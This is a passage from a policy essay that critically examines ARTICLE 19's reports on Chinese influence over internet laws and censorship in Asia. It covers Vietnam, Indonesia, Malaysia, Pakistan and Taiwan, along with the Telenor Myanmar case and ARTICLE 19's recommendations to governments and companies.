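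ARTICLE 19 also compares the two laws' data retention rules. Pakistan requires data to be kept for at least a year, while China requires network logs to be kept for six months. The European Union required phone and internet companies to keep such data for six months to two years, until its highest court struck down the directive in 2014. A retention rule is therefore poor evidence of Chinese authorship. Pakistan's 2023 data protection bill, which would require local storage, came late enough that its drafters could have borrowed from China, but evidence that they did is also missing.

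### Vietnam's law beside China's

Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law is the strongest example of a country learning from China. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security sent the draft to the National Assembly with a proposal that acknowledged having looked to China, among other countries. ARTICLE 19 also found that a senior Vietnamese propaganda official had cited China's internet laws as a model in 2010, and that the Vietnamese Communist Party's newspaper had analysed China's real-name rules and firewalls in 2011.

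ARTICLE 19 writes that Trần Đại Quang, the minister who later became president, drew on a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping in his book on cyberspace. The book came out in 2015, so the date given for the speech must be wrong. Xi had been using the relevant line, that there is no national security without cybersecurity, since 2014.

China's and Vietnam's cybersecurity laws both treat criticism of the ruling party as a cybersecurity problem, which is unusual in democracies. Article 12 of China's law forbids people to use the internet to overturn the socialist system or spread false information. Vietnam's law bans propaganda against the Socialist Republic, along with content that incites riots or causes "embarrassment". Both laws also require real names, and a Vietnamese decree in force since December 2024 makes social networks verify users through a local phone number or identity card.

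China and Vietnam have diverged on data localisation. Unlike China's rule for critical information infrastructure, Vietnam's mainly targets foreign platforms, and a 2022 decree exempts those companies from storing data locally if they remove content and hand over user information on request. Vietnam now uses the requirement as a threat to make Facebook and Google comply, rather than blocking their main services as China does. It began pressing foreign platforms with a 2013 decree, before China had a cybersecurity law. Vietnamese officials adapted Chinese ideas to a country where people already used American platforms.

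### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's contacts with China are well documented, but their effects are not. The country's cyber agency signed a memorandum with China's computer emergency response team in 2017 and another with the Cyberspace Administration in January 2021. ARTICLE 19 says the agreement with the Cyberspace Administration led to the agency's partnership with Huawei, but by its own account Huawei had already signed an agreement in 2019.

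The main legal evidence is Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which ARTICLE 19 reads as a commitment to cyber sovereignty. ARTICLE 19 also acknowledges that the law follows a worldwide trend and responds partly to threats from China. The law protects Indonesians' data from foreign companies, including Chinese ones, which makes it an odd example of Chinese influence. Indonesia's vague law on electronic information, which critics say threatens free speech, dates from 2008.

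Malaysia's main tool against online speech is Section 233 of a 1998 communications act, under which the authorities opened 444 investigations between 2020 and January 2023. In 2024, Parliament passed a Cybersecurity Bill that treats communications as critical information infrastructure and allows searches without independent review. ARTICLE 19 says the bill resembles China's approach, but that there "doesn't appear to have been any direct link" during the drafting.

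Malaysia's higher education ministry funded an academic paper on whether the country should copy China's laws against fake news. Malaysia introduced its own fake news law in 2021 and revoked it the same year. Someone in government was evidently interested in the Chinese example, but the paper's existence doesn't show that the law's drafters used it.

### Did China cause these controls?

The main rival explanation is that governments that want control choose their own tools, and buy from China when China has the best offer. Pakistan's switch from Sandvine to Geedge fits this well. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* observes that Geedge's foreign clients already had long records of surveillance and censorship, which also fits.

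The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless gives China a larger role, arguing that governments adopting Geedge's system also move towards Beijing's idea of normal internet governance. It adds that software updates can bring them features the company first tested in China. The point about updates is persuasive, since police may start using a function simply because it has appeared on the screen. Testing the claim about norms requires comparing policy before and after the purchase. In Pakistan, the regulator announced a plan to restrict unapproved VPNs in August 2024, after Geedge had arrived, but it had proposed something similar in 2020, before the equipment was there. The equipment may still have made the restrictions easier to enforce.

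Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes earlier evidence that China was exporting its model as circumstantial or uncertain. The Geedge files provide direct evidence of equipment exports, showing that a Chinese company sold censorship systems to Pakistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. In Myanmar, operators reportedly monitor up to 81 million connections at once, which a government could not do without a capable supplier. However, the sales don't show who wrote the buyers' laws.

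The German Marshall Fund found Chinese technology alongside Russian models of regulation in Central Asia, which makes the region the hardest case for the idea that countries adopt the rules of whoever supplies their equipment. Russia's surveillance system, SORM, requires phone and internet companies to install equipment that gives the security services direct access to traffic. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan have all adopted versions of it, although Kazakhstan has also bought from Geedge. Officials in the region share a Soviet legal inheritance with Russia and can read its laws in Russian, which probably influences how they draft laws more than the source of their equipment does.

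Vietnam fits the same pattern. The political scientist Nguyễn Khắc Giang, whom ARTICLE 19 cites, says that China and Vietnam tend to learn from each other because they share an ideology. If he is right, a ruling party borrows laws from governments like its own, and the presence of Chinese equipment does little to predict where China's rules will spread.

China defends itself by appealing to cyber sovereignty, and in its 2022 white paper it asks others to respect each country's choice of development path and model of governance. The evidence on Thailand, Malaysia and Pakistan partly supports this defence, since governments there wanted control for their own reasons. But China is treating a government's choice as its people's. In June 2018, tens of thousands of Vietnamese protested against the cybersecurity bill and a plan for special economic zones, and the government enacted the cybersecurity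 law anyway.

China does not always respect other countries' choices. In 2019, three journalists at Nepal's state news agency wrote about the Dalai Lama. According to ARTICLE 19, pressure from the Chinese embassy led Nepal's communications minister to order an investigation into them.

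## What the reports ask governments and companies to do

ARTICLE 19 bases its demands on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that join it. Under the treaty, a government may restrict expression only through a law precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The restriction must serve the legitimate aim of protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a government may not use a harsh measure where a milder one would work.

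Cambodia's gateway decree does badly on this test because "national income" is not one of the aims the treaty permits and "traditions" could mean almost anything. ARTICLE 19 notes that a UN expert has argued for applying a similar test to surveillance under the treaty's article on privacy.

The test applies regardless of the supplier's nationality, so Pakistan's first firewall, which came from Canada, had to meet the same standard as its Chinese successor. The treaty has less force in Malaysia, which has never joined it.

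For companies, the standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They call on companies to find out how their business may harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, and account for what they have done. They also call on states to protect people from abuses by companies and ensure that victims have a remedy. Where the risk is higher, as in armed conflicts, the principles call for closer checks. ARTICLE 19 wants these closer checks to also cover companies that work in, or with support from, authoritarian states with widespread abuses. But the principles are not legally binding on companies.

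### Demands on the four governments

In its 2024 report, ARTICLE 19 asks Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand to publish their digital agreements with China and to consider putting them in a public database. This would cost little and would settle many of the arguments about Chinese influence, since a memorandum that looks suspicious might only provide for a training course. It is unclear whether any of these governments has published one since.

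Publishing agreements does little good if journalists can't safely write about them. ARTICLE 19 asks Cambodia to stop persecuting journalists. In February 2023, Cambodia closed Voice of Democracy, one of its longest-running independent news outlets. The outlet had investigated digital cooperation with China, although ARTICLE 19 describes the closure as a reprisal for reporting on corruption in Prime Minister Hun Sen's family. ARTICLE 19 also asks Malaysia to finish drafting a right to information law. Malaysia had no such national law when ARTICLE 19 wrote the report, which made it hard for reporters to get these agreements.

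The other main demands differ by country:

- Cambodia should repeal the gateway decree and consult the public on digital projects and policies.
- Malaysia should buy 5G equipment through open procurement and stop putting arbitrary restrictions on internet platforms.
- Nepal should protect the rights of Tibetans, abandon its planned gateway and government intranet, and amend or drop its social media bill.
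- Thailand should rule out a gateway, repeal or amend its cybersecurity and computer crime laws, investigate abuses against Malay Muslims and release its Uyghur detainees.

Nepal went the other way with its social media block of September 2025.

ARTICLE 19 also asks Malaysia and Thailand to carry out human rights impact assessments of their partnerships with private companies. These are studies, done before or during a project, of how it may harm people's rights. For a camera system, an assessment could examine who can search the footage, how long the police keep it and whether a court can stop them. ARTICLE 19 considers independent assessments essential for any digital infrastructure project, especially one involving China. A government that wants cameras to watch its critics has little reason to commission an honest study, so the demand will probably work better when a lender or outside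 investor makes an assessment a condition of funding.

ARTICLE 19 also asks Malaysia and Thailand to end partnerships with suppliers that have a documented record of exporting technology used in abuses, such as Yitu and SenseTime in Malaysia and Megvii in Thailand. It would also exclude companies on existing sanctions lists. The lists it cites for these companies are mostly American, and the US also uses such lists in its rivalry with China. A Malaysian minister could reasonably refuse to let the US Commerce Department choose Malaysia's suppliers. Evidence of how a company's equipment was used in Xinjiang would be a better basis for exclusion, and ARTICLE 19 has some for all three companies.

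### Thailand's Uyghur detainees

Several hundred Uyghurs fleeing China reached southern Thailand in 2014. Thailand later sent 173 of them, mostly women and children, to Turkey and forcibly returned 109, mostly men and boys, to China. ARTICLE 19 calls the forced returns a blatant violation of non-refoulement, the rule against sending people back to a country where they face persecution or torture. About 50 Uyghurs were still detained when ARTICLE 19 published its report, and two others had died in custody in 2023.

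On 27 February 2025, Thailand deported 40 of the remaining detainees to China. The deportation was the clearest rejection by a government of any ARTICLE 19 recommendation, and the harm is hard to undo. The following month, the United States announced visa restrictions on Thai officials involved. ARTICLE 19 had asked Washington to hold allies such as Thailand to account, but the restrictions came too late to help the 40 men.

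### Telenor as a way to influence a company

ARTICLE 19 asks technology companies to include the risks of Chinese partnerships in their human rights impact assessments and to publish the results. It also asks them to share what they know with trusted outsiders, because companies often hear about infrastructure bids before the public does. It gives two examples of projects to avoid, both of which the companies abandoned: Google's censored search engine for China (Dragonfly) and a Facebook-Google cable to Hong Kong.

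The report's main example of how outsiders could apply pressure is Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. Telenor is one of the two largest shareholders in CelcomDigi, which partners with Huawei and ZTE in Malaysia. Telenor says it follows the Guiding Principles, so campaigners could press it to raise those partnerships with CelcomDigi. The Norwegian state could add pressure, since it owns 53.97 per cent of Telenor, according to Digi.no's *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*.

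This leverage is limited and may not last. Telenor and the Malaysian group Axiata each own 33.1 per cent of CelcomDigi, so Telenor can ask questions but cannot cancel a contract alone. Analysts expect Telenor to sell its stake, according to Wong's *Telenor could exit CelcomDigi as early as 2027* (2026). Telenor has been leaving Asia. It sold its Pakistani business in December 2025 and agreed in January 2026 to sell its shares in Thailand's True, a ZTE customer. Telenor said the True sale would help it become "more Nordic-centric". It completed the first part of that sale in March 2026, according to Euronext's *Telenor completes tranche 1 of sale of shares in True* (2026).

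Telenor's record in Myanmar also makes it an awkward champion of human rights. After the military coup of February 2021, its subsidiary there gave the junta sensitive data on customers, including hundreds of opponents and others at risk of arrest. Telenor says it had to comply to keep its employees safe. Hallam (2026) reported in *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data* that a Swedish non-profit had brought a class action in Norway over the data.

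In September 2026, Norwegian police said they were investigating Telenor on suspicion of aiding crimes against humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). The company is a formal suspect but has not been indicted. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken* reports that police also suspect Telenor of breaking sanctions law when it sold its Myanmar subsidiary in March 2022, because the sale included sanctioned surveillance equipment and the foreign ministry had not approved it.

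The Myanmar case gives campaigners a stronger argument than the voluntary principles do, because Telenor's directors now have a criminal investigation to consider. It also shows the danger of telling a company simply to leave. When Telenor sold its network in Myanmar, the new owner kept the surveillance equipment. If Telenor sells its CelcomDigi shares to an investor with no interest in human rights, Huawei and ZTE will still supply the network, and campaigners will lose their contact in Oslo.

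Norway's government has been reluctant to disclose how it uses its influence. It refused to give a parliamentary committee access to its discussions with Telenor about Myanmar, and the committee opened an inquiry in December 2025.

### "If not us, then China"

ARTICLE 19 says that democracies and technology companies should not sell infrastructure or dual-use technology to any government where the risk of abuse is high. Dual-use technology has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, the same equipment can manage network congestion or block a newspaper's website. Companies and governments sometimes defend such sales by saying that a Chinese company would otherwise make them, an excuse ARTICLE 19 rejects.

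Companies that defend selling censorship technology by saying a competitor would replace them are sometimes right about the competitor. Pakistan did replace Sandvine with Geedge. But that does not justify Sandvine's original sale, which helped Pakistan censor people for years. Refusing to sell can also have more effect if it covers components. The American and French companies whose components Geedge used could at least have made the replacement slower or more expensive.

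Myanmar is evidence against a subtler version of the excuse, that people are safer with a Western company running the network. Telenor had publicly committed itself to human rights and still handed over the data. An operator with staff in the country may have little choice once soldiers give orders.

ARTICLE 19 applies the same rule to "infrastructure" as to dual-use technology and does not say which infrastructure it covers. Refusing to sell a government filtering equipment does its citizens almost no harm, but refusing to sell it a mobile network could leave a village without a signal or give Huawei the whole market. Taken literally, the rule might keep Ericsson and Nokia out of Cambodia, which would increase the dependence on China that ARTICLE 19 wants to reduce. A ban limited to interception, filtering and facial recognition systems would avoid this. Ordinary networks could then be sold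 under a public contract, with limits on remote access.

### Who would pay for an alternative

ARTICLE 19 advises Nepal to look for partners who don't demand repressive policies in return for better connectivity, which it says Nepal needs to move out of the UN's group of least developed countries. It accepts that China's "relatively cheap technological solutions" are attractive. The advice is sensible if such partners exist and will match China's prices, but a poor country may know the risks of Chinese equipment and still buy it because it can't afford anything else.

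ARTICLE 19 calls for more funding for connectivity, especially for open-source technology and digital public infrastructure. It wants the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, to help create a market for alternative suppliers. Open-source software lets outsiders check the code and can save on licence fees, but masts, cables and electricity make up much of the cost of connecting a mountain district. In its recommendations, ARTICLE 19 doesn't estimate the cost or say how donors should divide it.

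Some of the sums are small. Nepal's Chinese police radios, for example, cost US$5.5 million. Another donor could have removed Nepal's financial reason to accept them by paying for a different system without asking for coverage near the Tibetan border. For national 5G networks, which cost far more, cheap loans would probably matter more than grants.

ARTICLE 19 also wanted the United States to give more money and training to civil society groups that monitor their governments' dealings with China. It suggested expanding the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, a programme under the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department that July. Washington could still fund this work through other channels, but USAID's closure strengthens China's argument that it is the more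 dependable partner.

Other advice to Washington doesn't depend on USAID. ARTICLE 19 asks the US government to give human rights as much weight as security and trade, and warns against embracing repressive governments such as Vietnam's just because they are useful against China. It also urges internet freedom groups to address the colonial legacies and power inequalities that make cyber sovereignty appealing. This partly answers the complaint about American dominance, though ARTICLE 19 doesn't say how the groups should do so.

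### Taiwan and the seven priorities of 2025

The 2025 report ends with seven priorities, most of them about Taiwan. ARTICLE 19 asks other countries to support Taiwan's participation in international discussions on cybersecurity, encourage governments to consult the public on draft laws, and help regional networks collect evidence of digital repression while protecting local groups from reprisals. It asks Taiwan's government to write protections for privacy, expression and access to information into law, and to promote rights-based cybersecurity abroad. It also asks Taiwanese civil society to help document the harm done by Digital Silk Road projects, and Taiwanese companies and civic technologists to help set international standards. None of the seven priorities is addressed specifically to Indonesia, Pakistan or Vietnam, the countries the report studies.

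Taiwan is a demanding test for a rights-based approach because a government under serious threat could easily find reasons to censor. Taiwan's government recorded an average of 2.4 million cyberattacks a day in 2024, twice as many as in 2023.

ARTICLE 19 mainly argues that Taiwan separates network security from the regulation of online speech. Audrey Tang, the first head of its Ministry of Digital Affairs, said that regulating content was not the ministry's job, even during a public dispute in 2022 over a draft law on online platforms. Tang also rejected proposals to make users' IP addresses public. In China, the Cyberspace Administration handles both security and censorship, so an official can treat an unwelcome article as a security threat. Separate agencies make that harder, though another ministry can still propose censorship.

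The model also includes public participation. Taiwan posts draft laws on an online platform where citizens can comment. When the government was drafting its Cyber Security Management Act, people asked when officials should be able to inspect private companies and how to prevent abuse. The drafters narrowed the range of companies covered, but left the frequency and methods of inspections to later regulations.

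The dispute over electronic identity cards is a more persuasive example, because the government had to suspend its plan in 2021. It had announced the cards in 2018 and intended to introduce them in 2020. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights objected to the lack of privacy safeguards and got more than 200 experts to support a petition against making the cards compulsory.

ARTICLE 19 admits several weaknesses in the model. The digital ministry refuses to publish its list of products banned as security risks, saying disclosure would help China. Critics say this secrecy makes it harder to hold the industry accountable. An anonymous expert told ARTICLE 19 that the ministry has very little power to set cybersecurity norms. Companies also have no clear way to challenge government audit results.

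Even in Taiwan, politicians from the Democratic Progressive Party proposed cyber sovereignty in 2017, and the National Security Act now extends national security to cyberspace within Taiwan's territory. ARTICLE 19 says that the proposal culminated in this provision of the Act, but also that attempts to embrace cyber sovereignty have so far failed. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The name of Taiwan's official strategy, "Cybersecurity is National Security", sounds much like the Chinese approach that ARTICLE 19 criticises. The two approaches differ mainly in what citizens can do when the government goes too far.

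Taiwan's model is difficult to export. Any government can set up a comment website or divide a ministry in two, but Taiwan's consultations matter because voters can remove the government, newspapers can criticise it and campaigners can organise without going to prison. Vietnam's government passed its cybersecurity law despite mass protests, so an online comment form is unlikely to have stopped it. Malaysia, Indonesia and Nepal are better candidates for the model because they have competitive elections and active civil society groups. Public pressure can sometimes work under harsher governments too, as when Thailand's military rulers dropped their internet gateway plan in 2015.

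Taiwan's diplomatic position is a further obstacle. None of the seven countries in the two reports formally recognises Taiwan, and Nepal's prime minister assured Xi Jinping in 2023 that his support for the One China policy was "firm and unshakeable". An official in Kathmandu might therefore find it easier to adopt Taiwan's consultation rules without naming Taiwan as the source.
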